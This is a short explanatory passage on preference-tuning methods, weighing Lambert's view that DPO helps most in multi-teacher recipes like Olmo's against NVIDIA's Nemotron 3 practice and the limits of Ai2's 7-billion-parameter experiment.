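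Lambert also thinks that DPO works well in recipes like Olmo's, which combine data from many teacher models, and may help less in cleaner ones. Nemotron 3 Ultra fits his first guess, since NVIDIA has large engineering resources and built it without a DPO stage. But he also lists Nemotron 3 as a family that used an offline stage combining DPO with another loss, so NVIDIA's practice may vary between models.

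Ai2's experiment can't settle the matter because it tested DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model trained largely on other models' reasoning, the kind of model Lambert expects DPO to help most. A better test would run the same four combinations on a much larger model whose fine-tuning data came from a single source.
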